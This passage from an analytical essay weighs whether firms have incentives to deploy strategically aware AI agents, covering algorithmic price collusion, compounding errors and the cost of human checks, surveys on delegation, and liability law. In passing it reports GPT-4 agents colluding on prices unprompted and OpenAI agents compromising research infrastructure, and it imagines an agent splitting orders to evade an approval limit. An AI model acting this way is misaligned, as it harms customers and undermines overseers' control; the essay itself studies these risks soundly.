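Here α is the weight on new experience and δ the weight on the future. The program starts by trying prices more or less at random and gradually settles on those with the highest *Q*. Nothing in it represents what a customer, a firm or a price is.

To measure the result, the researchers compared profits with two benchmarks, the profit π_C that the firms would earn if they competed in the ordinary way and the profit π_M that they would earn as a single monopolist:

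Δ = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C)

The programs typically reached a Δ between 70% and 90% without exchanging any messages. They also learned what looks like deterrence. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. If the programs gave no weight to the future, prices fell towards the competitive level.

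A person who set prices like this would need to anticipate retaliation, but the program gets the same benefit from a table of past results. It has neither strategic awareness nor, by Carlsmith's definition, agentic planning, since it never consults a model of what its actions lead to. In one respect, more knowledge can even hurt. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that programs set much more competitive prices when they also used basic facts about demand to work out what they would have earned at other prices.

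However, Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A firm that changed its price every hour would take more than fifty years to complete 500,000 rounds, so it would first have to train the program in a simulation built by someone who understands the market.

There is also evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't observe which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices. Margins rose by about 9% on average after stations apparently adopted the software, but only where they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, and rose by about 28% if both did. The increase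 took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. The study doesn't reveal how the software worked, but setting petrol prices hardly requires a program to know what it could do with more computing power.

Drivers paid for these gains. A better bargaining agent, as in Project Deal, helps its owner whether or not the other side has one, although the two upgrades cancel out if both sides have them. In the German duopolies, by contrast, the first station to adopt the software gained nothing until its rival did the same. A single station would therefore have had little reason to pay for the software's effect on competition, although it might have bought it to save staff time. The law also limits how far firms can profit in this way.

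Language models can reach high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into a market much like Calvano's. The agents kept notes on their plans, and within 300 rounds they settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected prices. Agents warned against undermining profitability charged more, and wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars, than agents told that lower prices usually sell more.

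GPT-4 could presumably do this because its training data included writing about price wars. That general knowledge replaced most of the practice the simple programs needed, and a firm in a new or changing market might pay for it. If the pump manufacturer sells spare parts online against one competitor, a cheap learning program may eventually set prices about as profitably as a strategically aware agent would. But a foundry's last spare capacity is sold only once, so the program would have no past results to learn from.

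## How errors and the cost of checking limit delegation

An agent that could win a foundry's spare capacity is worth little if it usually makes a mistake before it gets there. Suppose the pump manufacturer asks its free purchasing agent to bring in a new foundry. The agent has to find candidates, send drawings, chase quotes, arrange samples and compare terms, which might take fifty steps. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the job, it completes n steps with probability p^n:

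| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how long a job can be if it has to succeed with probability s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the limit is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step can take 69 steps if its owner accepts an even chance of success, but only 10 if the owner wants 90%, and one if the owner wants 99%. Researchers often report the length of task that a model completes half the time, but a manufacturer that signs contracts based on an agent's work will want much shorter runs.

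By the same formula, an agent that is 99.9% reliable at each step can, with the same overall chance of success, complete tasks about ten times as long as an agent that is 99% reliable. A gain that looks trivial on a test of single steps may therefore make a long job possible.

### When a check is worth its cost

The manufacturer can shorten the runs by having the purchasing manager look at the work along the way. Assume that each step costs $1 in computing and delay, that each check costs $5 of her time, and that she always finds a mistake, after which the agent repeats everything since the last check. With n steps between checks, the agent needs 1/p^n attempts on average, so each stretch costs (5 + n) / p^n dollars. For the whole fifty-step job, that comes to:

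| Steps between checks | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $316 | $303 | $300 |
| 5 | $129 | $105 | $101 |
| 10 | **$125** | $83 | $76 |
| 25 | $216 | **$77** | $62 |
| 50 (one check at the end) | $715 | $91 | **$58** |

One long run costs nearly six times as much as five short ones with the least reliable agent, while checks along the way waste money with the most reliable one. A company can therefore have a good commercial reason to limit how long an agent works between checks, even if it has never thought about AI risk. This reason weakens as agents improve.

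The table assumes that a mistake does no harm until somebody finds it. That is roughly true of a spreadsheet, but the agent can't unsend an offer to a foundry. A check before such a step is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average:

c < (1 − p) × d × L

Here c is the cost of the check, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a mistake, and L is what the mistake would cost. If the agent is 99% reliable, the check costs $5 and the manager catches every mistake, she should check any step where a mistake would cost more than $500. She might let the agent request quotes by itself but check every large order.

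Easy checks can also justify longer runs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that lets AI carry out several steps in a row and checks only the final output. In one of their examples, three steps would take a worker 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and the AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Checking the last step's output takes 4 units. If the firm assigned each step separately, the worker would do the first two and the AI the third, which would take an average of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 units of the worker's time. If the AI does all three and tries again until the result is right, the worker spends an average of 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units checking, even though about three in four attempts fail.

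In this model, firms lengthen unattended runs in jumps. Small improvements in the AI often change nothing, until one makes it worthwhile to reorganise the whole sequence. If firms have kept unattended runs short for a period, that is therefore weak evidence that they will continue to do so.

In the model, the AI can retry without penalty and the final check reveals any failure. Software comes close to this, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Bargaining is very different, because a foundry that has received three insulting offers from the manufacturer won't judge the fourth on its own, and the manager can't quickly tell whether a finished deal was the best available. The jobs where strategic awareness should help most are therefore among the hardest to leave to an unsupervised agent.

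### Where the formula fails

Mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose the agent makes no errors on nine jobs in ten but misunderstands the tenth, perhaps because the castings use an unusual alloy, and gets only 90% of the steps right there. It still averages 99% reliability per step, but it completes a fifty-step job without error 90% of the time, compared with 61% if its mistakes were independent. Clustered mistakes therefore make long runs more likely to succeed on average, but they also make checking harder, because a second copy of the same model will probably misunderstand the same alloy. Anthropic had this problem in its office shop, where the agent and its AI boss shared many blind spots.

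Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models in this test had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model was right less than half the time.

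To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more errors the model made. Much larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The best of these, GPT-5 (2025), could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, which by the simple formula requires 99.99% reliability per step. Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, managed 432. The researchers warn that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real jobs, since a real agent has many possible actions and several acceptable plans.

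Finally, an agent can notice and correct its own mistakes. If the purchasing agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects four out of five before they matter, its effective error rate is 0.2%, and its chance of completing fifty steps rises from 61% to 90%. This is easiest when feedback is quick, as when an email bounces. An agent that has offended a foundry's staff may not find out until they stop replying. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, argues that models need long tasks split into parts to remain stable. If this is right, there is a technical reason to use bounded parts like Drexler's services, regardless of what buyers think of free agents.

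### How firms limited their agents in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give the most detailed account of how firms set these limits in practice. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results cover the 20 case studies and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

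They found that 68% of the deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. (The first limit is "at most 10" in the abstract but "fewer than 10" in the main text.) Sixteen of the 20 case studies used a fixed workflow. For example, one agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in a sealed-off environment with strict tests.

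The teams were much less restrained in their choice of model. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, mostly frontier ones from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 used them without further training. They said the cost of running even an expensive model was negligible compared with the cost of the doctors' and engineers' time it saved. Fine-tuning took a lot of work, and they would have had to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model.

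So these firms narrow the deployment and leave the model as it is. The insurer could use its model's strategic knowledge by changing only the permissions and the workflow. Meanwhile, its spending goes to frontier model developers and is an incentive in Carlsmith's wide sense.

The study measured autonomy, and its questions to the teams did not cover whether their agents understood rivals or planned around anyone's dependence. A limit on steps reveals little about either, because an agent could use nine steps to draft a three-year plan to weaken a foundry's bargaining position and then wait for a person to approve it.

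Branwen's argument that firms will remove people because people are slow is weaker where fast responses aren't needed, and 66% of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. In the case studies, 15 of the 20 systems could run in the background. For most of these users, an agent that needs a few minutes is already far faster than the staff it helps. Respondents kept their agents under close control, but 83% of those who had compared agents with other software or with human work preferred the agent.

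Respondents most often ranked reliability as their top development challenge (38%), compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The interviewed teams dealt with unreliability mainly by limiting the damage an agent's errors could do. Some let an agent read a system but not change it, others tested its changes in a separate environment before using them, and some gave it only the access rights of the employee it was helping.

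The sample limits what can be concluded. The researchers started with teams in their own professional networks and expanded from there, and most of those teams were in the Americas. They advertised the survey at conferences on agents, in online courses and on social media. Every question was optional, so the figure of 68% is based on 60 answers. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

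Research prototypes took more steps than deployed agents. Pan and colleagues think this is because developers scale back their ambitions before deployment. But some prototypes may have been newer, in which case they could show where deployed agents were heading.

### How far firms had loosened the limits by 2026

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many firms have relaxed their limits on delegation, although the figures vary widely with the question. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said that AI in their organisation could now decide and act on matters that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, a Russian news item, reports on a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300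 executives in 25 countries, in which only 10% of organisations let agents decide without human approval across several business functions at once.

Both figures can be right. A company that lets an agent reset passwords without asking counts towards the 70%, but it counts towards the 10% only if agents also act alone in areas such as finance and purchasing. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior leaders, has the most relevant data. In it, 41% said their organisation let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% said it let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% said it let them sign and execute contracts. About a fifth of these large organisations therefore claim to have given some agent roughly the authority that the free purchasing agent would need. But 55% still named the reliability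 or judgement of agents among their three main barriers to deployment, and the survey doesn't include the size of the contracts.

Survey figures on unsupervised AI can easily mislead. In Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half of 3,600 managers said that their AI systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The figure was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, and nearly as high, at 56%, for robotic process automation, which is usually ordinary software that repeats a set sequence of clicks. A system can run without supervision because it is trustworthy or because it is too simple to do anything surprising, and only the first case suggests that firms are giving up narrowed deployments.

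These results also come from managers describing their own organisations, often in surveys connected to firms that sell AI controls or advice about them. Those firms benefit when people believe that organisations have delegated more to AI than they can control.

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI also stayed the same, at 37%. That share might have risen if using more agents quickly led to more profit, but the question covered all uses of AI and didn't ask how large the contribution was.

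In McKinsey's survey, 6% of respondents were "high performers", meaning they attributed at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and called its value significant. They were more than three times as likely as other respondents to be scaling agents in most business functions, and were also more likely to have decided when a person needs to check a model's output. There were only 92 of them and the survey can't show cause and effect, but the results don't support the idea that firms profit from agents by dropping human checks.

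EY found a similar pattern among the 6% of its respondents who could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of these, 54% trusted agents with financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. EY notes that this is a correlation. One possible explanation, based on the formula for checks, is that a firm that can reverse a wrong payment within an hour loses less from it, and so has less reason to approve every payment in advance.

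OpenAI's researchers have better access to frontier models than almost any customer. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of human labour. The agents' success rates generally rose from January to July. However, even among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

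These numbers are rough. An AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A researcher who adds a requirement midway may also count as intervening, even though the agent did nothing wrong. Still, expert users at a leading developer gave agents a huge amount of work and kept steering them, and timidity or ignorance of what the models could do is unlikely to be the reason.

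### Salesforce's return to scripts

Some sellers of agents have put fixed rules back into their products. The best-known case is Salesforce, a business-software company whose Agentforce product lets customers build agents. In October 2025, Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* described a new feature called Agent Script, which Salesforce said offered "more determinism and more control". Two months later, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on large language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quoted Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions.

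Another Salesforce representative told Salesforce Ben, a site for users of the company's products, that in financial services or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay". By the simple formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step task correctly only about 90% of the time, so it fails in about one case in ten.

An independent blog post, *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, mocks the idea that Salesforce had retreated from AI. Its objection is fair about the product, because Agent Script still uses a language model to interpret requests and write replies. But Salesforce moved some decisions from the model to ordinary code, so this is a narrowed deployment.

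Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes two of the company's own agents. One quizzed sales staff on new products, but it drifted towards minor technical details that no salesperson needed, until Salesforce added fixed controls. The other answered customers' questions and was told to be helpful, which it interpreted so broadly that it recommended competitors' software. Salesforce then forbade it to mention any other company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce eventually fixed this by telling the agent to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee.

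In the second case, the strict rule failed because the job required some judgement about whose interests were at stake. Such judgement is only a small part of strategic awareness, and the agent didn't need to represent what could be gained from power over a customer. But the case suggests that rules work best for routine sequences and worst where interests conflict, as they do in most negotiations. The story comes from a company promoting its mixture of rules and models, so it is more an illustration than a test.

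### Whether the limits will last

Salesforce compares its agents to interns, who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove reliable. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may instead last as a deliberate design principle. Either could happen under the formula for checks. If a check costs $5 and the reviewer is perfect, raising the agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% raises the loss at which a check is worth its cost from $500 to $5,000. The manufacturer would then drop most checks if it gave the agent the same jobs as before, but keep them all if it used the better agent for decisions where a mistake costs ten times as much.

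OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that limits can even tighten as models improve. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the system it trained them in, then restored it with many more restrictions. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of that drop, which is consistent with some researchers switching to a weaker model that they could use more freely. These limits responded to the danger of a capable model, which is somewhat different from the problem of ordinary mistakes.

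Human attention is another constraint. A reviewer who sees 999 good decisions for every bad one will probably stop reading carefully, so d in the formula falls as the agent improves. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, compares many such reviews to signing a form that nobody reads. If the manager catches only half the mistakes, the check is worth half as much, and the manufacturer may as well drop it for many orders. Firms can also keep a useless check because it looks responsible, and a survey would then count it as human oversight even though it hardly limits the agent.

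Some organisations may again tighten limits they have loosened. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* reports the research firm Gartner's forecast that four in ten organisations will demote or decommission autonomous agents over the next year because of governance failures. Gartner sells advice on this subject, and its forecast doesn't cover how many agents those organisations will add elsewhere.

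The manufacturer is likely to keep checking the agent's most strategic decisions for much longer than its routine orders. Suppose a bad mistake in negotiating for scarce capacity would cost $200,000, and a proper review takes a day of the manager's time, which costs $500. If she would catch the mistake, the review pays for itself until the agent gets fewer than one in 400 such negotiations wrong. To be 95% confident from experience that the error rate is that low, the manufacturer would have to see about 1,200 negotiations in a row without a mistake, and it might have three a year. It could rely on the agent's record with other customers, but they would have different foundries and contracts.

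As with Drexler's advisers, the manager's review restricts what the agent may do but not what it understands. The cost of mistakes therefore gives companies a strong reason to require a person to approve strategic decisions, but a much weaker reason to buy a system without strategic awareness.

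## Whether users prefer predictable tools

A manager who has to approve every strategic decision might still dislike working with an agent that plans strategically. If most people simply prefer software that doesn't surprise them, narrowed systems have an appeal that better performance elsewhere won't easily overcome. However, "predictable" can mean at least three things to a user:

- *Repeatable output.* The system gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. The price predictor does this, but a language model may rank the same three quotes differently on Monday and on Thursday.
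- *Staying within instructions.* The system may do many different things, but it never exceeds the price ceiling or writes to a foundry that the manager has ruled out.
- *Ease of correction.* The manager can see what the system is about to do, change it, and undo it if she notices a mistake later.

Repeatable output is a disadvantage in bargaining. If the free purchasing agent always raised its offer by 4% after a second refusal, the foundries would soon learn to refuse twice. But a system can plan strategically and still follow instructions and accept correction, as an experienced human buyer does. Her employer can't predict exactly what she will say in a negotiation, but she keeps to her budget and changes course when told to.

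An agent that understands power might follow instructions better, because it could see that splitting a large order in two to stay under an approval limit defeats the limit's purpose. It could also use that understanding to evade the limit, so a buyer would need some assurance about the agent's aims. Carlsmith deals with that problem in his premise about alignment.

Buyers who insist on repeatable output do not need to choose a narrowed model, because ordinary code can take over the decisions that must not vary, as it did at Salesforce.

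### What workers say

A team at Stanford asked people which parts of their jobs they wanted AI agents to do. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks that people do on a computer. It grades human involvement on five levels:

- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
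- H2: the agent needs minimal human input.
- H3: the agent and the person form an equal partnership and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

H3 was the dominant choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45%), though this doesn't mean that 45% of workers chose it. When workers described in their own words how they would use AI, 16.5% mentioned fully automating some part of their work. About 23% wanted a supportive assistant, and another 23% described a system with a specific role.

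The question's wording makes the preference for partnership hard to interpret. Workers had to say how much collaboration with the AI system "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answered "moderate" may have been predicting what the technology could do, without wanting to stay involved. Workers chose more human involvement than AI experts did for 47.5% of the tasks. Shao and colleagues read this as a preference for human agency, but workers may also have had less confidence in the technology.

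Another part of the survey came closer to measuring a preference. Workers were asked how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do the task completely. The average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, even after the survey had prompted workers to think about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. Only about 7% of tasks averaged "a lot" or higher, and 6% averaged "slightly" or lower.

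The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of favourable responses, was to free up time for high-value work. By that reasoning, the purchasing manager would hand over the quotes but keep the negotiation.

Her employer might decide otherwise, since workers often don't choose what their company buys. Workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks where they feared for their jobs. A manager who likes haggling therefore has a reason to oppose the free agent, and the manufacturer's accounts don't show it. Of the 28% of workers who voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI, 45% doubted its accuracy, capability or reliability, and 23% feared that it would replace them. A better agent might win over the first group but would probably alarm the second more.

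### What consumers say

Consumers often want human oversight of AI in general but give it up in particular cases. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, in which seven in ten agreed that human oversight remains essential. But 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months. These results are compatible because EY's examples of such AI include software that refills a shopping cart, and a person can let software reorder washing powder while still wanting a doctor to check a diagnosis.

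EY also asked what people hoped to gain when organisations use AI. Faster service and lower prices each got 57%, while only 25% wanted to make fewer decisions themselves. Customers who didn't choose this last option might still pay for a strategically aware agent if it got them lower prices.

One poll asked directly about a strategic task, negotiating the price of a major purchase. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports that 28% of 1,126 American adults surveyed in June 2026 definitely or probably would let AI do this for them without oversight. That share tied with handling phone calls and messages as the highest for any task YouGov asked all respondents about. 65% definitely wouldn't let AI fly their plane without oversight, although flying a plane requires much less understanding of leverage than bargaining does. People seem to have judged these tasks mainly by what could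 go wrong.

Among people who used AI at least daily, 52% were willing to let it negotiate, compared with 8% of those who never used it. Using AI may make people trust it more, or people who already trust it may use it more.

How much authority people say they will give an agent depends heavily on the question. TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* reports on an Accenture survey of more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries. In that survey, 74% would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but only 9% would let an agent complete purchases autonomously. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes another 2026 survey, which asked 5,154 American adults about decisions such as hiring, loans and parole.

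| What AI would do without human oversight | Share in favour | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Redeem loyalty offers or discounts | 36% | EY |
| Negotiate the price of a major purchase | 28% | YouGov |
| Make financial investment decisions | 14% | EY |
| Shop and complete the purchase | 9% | Accenture |
| Make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole | under 10% | Rutgers |

The surveys offered different sets of answers, so small differences between the rows mean little. The Rutgers question is also about AI that makes decisions about people, whereas the others are about AI that acts on their behalf. Someone who would never let AI decide on parole might still be happy to have it negotiate the price of a car.

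Many people want something between a passive tool and a free agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes a survey in which 289 American adults who had used AI before evaluated situations drawn from 45 uses of AI agents. In their written answers, they often wanted AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final say. In The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, 50% of 2,026 American adults said human support when something goes wrong would increase their trust, and 42% said the same of being able to reverse mistakes. SEON sells fraud prevention, so it benefits from such worries, but 68% of respondents already used an agent at least weekly.

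These are mostly requests for systems that are easy to correct, which a narrowed deployment can provide. They don't show whether anyone would prefer an agent that understands less.

### What users of a coding agent do

Records of how people use agents avoid some of the problems of surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

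Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections.

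This looks like a shift from advance control to easy correction, but some of the increase in automatic approval may come from cautious users dropping out. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

Users pay much more attention to plans than to individual steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. A user may reject a plan simply because it leaves something out, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people want to decide the direction of the work and don't much care about approving each step.

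In the manufacturer's case, the manager would approve emails to foundries with little scrutiny but argue about whether to support a second foundry at a loss.

Approving every step may not give people much control. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, though they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. That check has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026, so later figures on automatic approval will partly reflect Anthropic's choice of default.

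This evidence concerns autonomy in programming, where results are easy to check. In a negotiation, a user can easily notice that an agent has ignored a price ceiling but may miss a poor bargain, as Project Deal's participants did. Customers may therefore come to trust an agent to negotiate because it is obedient and pleasant to use, whether or not it negotiates well.

### OpenClaw

Some people will give an agent far more access than security experts recommend. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that manages calendars, summarises emails and sends reminders. *Agents Unleashed*, an article about the excitement around it, explains that the developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and that it took off after a post on the technology site Hacker News in late January. By 15 February, less than three months after the first version of the code, it had 600 contributors and 196,000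 stars on GitHub, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). (GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and users give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval.)

OpenClaw can run commands on its user's computer, read files and email, and use websites where the user is logged in. The Biggish's *OpenClaw's 21,000 exposed instances* reports that when OpenClaw had 148,000 GitHub stars, security researchers had found over 21,000 installations that anyone on the internet could reach and that leaked configuration data. *OpenClaw surpasses React*, which puts the star count at 316,000, reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 42,900 exposed installations in March.

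Stars and exposed installations had both roughly doubled, so there is no sign that the warnings made users more careful. This comparison is rough because the two counts may have used different methods and both come from small websites.

These numbers show that tens of thousands of people probably ran the agent insecurely, but many may have done so without realising that strangers could reach their installation. GitHub stars don't measure regular use, and people who install experimental software from GitHub are unusually tolerant of problems. Convenience clearly mattered a lot to them. An assistant that can't read email can't summarise it, so wide access was part of what made OpenClaw useful.

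At least one company thought other customers would want something safer. AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address, advertised a version of OpenClaw as easy to use and secure. Willison thought this looked like vaporware because people could only reserve a username.

OpenClaw's popularity is evidence of demand for agents that can act freely, but few of its advertised tasks gave the agent much reason to plan with an understanding of power.

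### How a little control changes people's choices

Psychologists who study forecasting have found that people can judge software too harshly for its mistakes, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, the two researchers explain that people are often content to use an algorithm until they see it err, then tend to abandon it even if their own mistakes are larger or more frequent.

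*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes a way to reduce people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This was true even when the researchers severely restricted how much participants could change.

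The pump manufacturer's manager might therefore reject a price predictor that was wrong last quarter, but accept it if she could move each forecast up or down by 2%. Her adjustment would hardly affect the result, and the predictor would be no more reliable.

In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is consistent with findings that people distrust algorithms if they start with some confidence in them and lose it after seeing mistakes. If so, a seller of agents could win customers easily but lose them after the first embarrassing error, unless the product lets customers intervene.

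These experiments involved numerical forecasts, which a person can adjust before anyone acts on them. An agent would have to show the manager its draft or let her set limits in advance to give her similar control over a negotiation. If people react to agents as they did to forecasts, even modest controls could make a purchasing agent that hasn't been narrowed much more acceptable. A company selling such an agent might satisfy many customers with a price ceiling and an edit button, while the agent continued to use every foundry's weaknesses in its planning.

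## How liability and insurance change the calculation

A price ceiling and an edit button may win over the purchasing manager, but they don't settle who pays when the agent makes an expensive mistake. Suppose the free purchasing agent earns the pump manufacturer $5 more per deal than the workflow does, but now and then causes a $50,000 loss that the workflow would have avoided. Let *g* be the extra gain per deal, *L* the loss, *q* the chance of that loss in any one deal, and *s* the share of it that the manufacturer has to pay. The agent is worth using as long as

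q < g / (s × L)

If the manufacturer pays for everything, the threshold is 5 / 50,000, or one deal in 10,000. If it pays only a fifth, the threshold rises to one in 2,000.

Between those two thresholds, the agent is profitable for its owner but a net loss for society as a whole. At a rate of one in 5,000, it causes an average loss of $10 a deal. A manufacturer that pays a fifth of that loss gains $3 a deal ($5 − $2), while other people lose $8.

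Rules about who pays can therefore make the same agent a good or a bad purchase. The trigger for payment also matters for the Incentives premise. A rule could make a firm pay more because its system planned with an understanding of power, because no person approved what the system did, or because the output was wrong. Only the first rule gives buyers a direct reason to want a system that understands less. The second favours narrowed deployments, and the third favours the system that makes the fewest costly mistakes, which may well be the most capable one.

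### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could apply for the discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused the refund, and he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

The tribunal decided for Moffatt in 2024. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used its chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded him $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. In response to the airline's defence, the tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions"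 (quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among legal scholars; Daly, Allan and Low, 2024).

In this case, the airline was held liable for a faulty output. The chatbot made no plans, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released. A scripted help page with the same mistake could have cost the airline just as much. The decision doesn't bind other courts, so it illustrates ordinary negligence law more than it sets a new rule about AI.

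Autonomy can still matter somewhat in negligence law, because the standard is reasonable care. A court would probably expect closer supervision of an agent that signs contracts than of a chatbot that quotes fares. If so, the manager's reviews help the manufacturer both by preventing losses and by giving it a defence when a loss occurs anyway. But a court would have little reason to examine how well the agent understood leverage unless it had used that understanding to cause the harm.

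### California's rule on autonomous AI

California has ruled out a version of Air Canada's argument by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

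AB 316 bars firms from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. If that defence worked, a firm could lower its legal risk by removing the manager from the process, since there would be nobody left to blame. The law removes that incentive, but it doesn't make an autonomous system more expensive than a supervised one.

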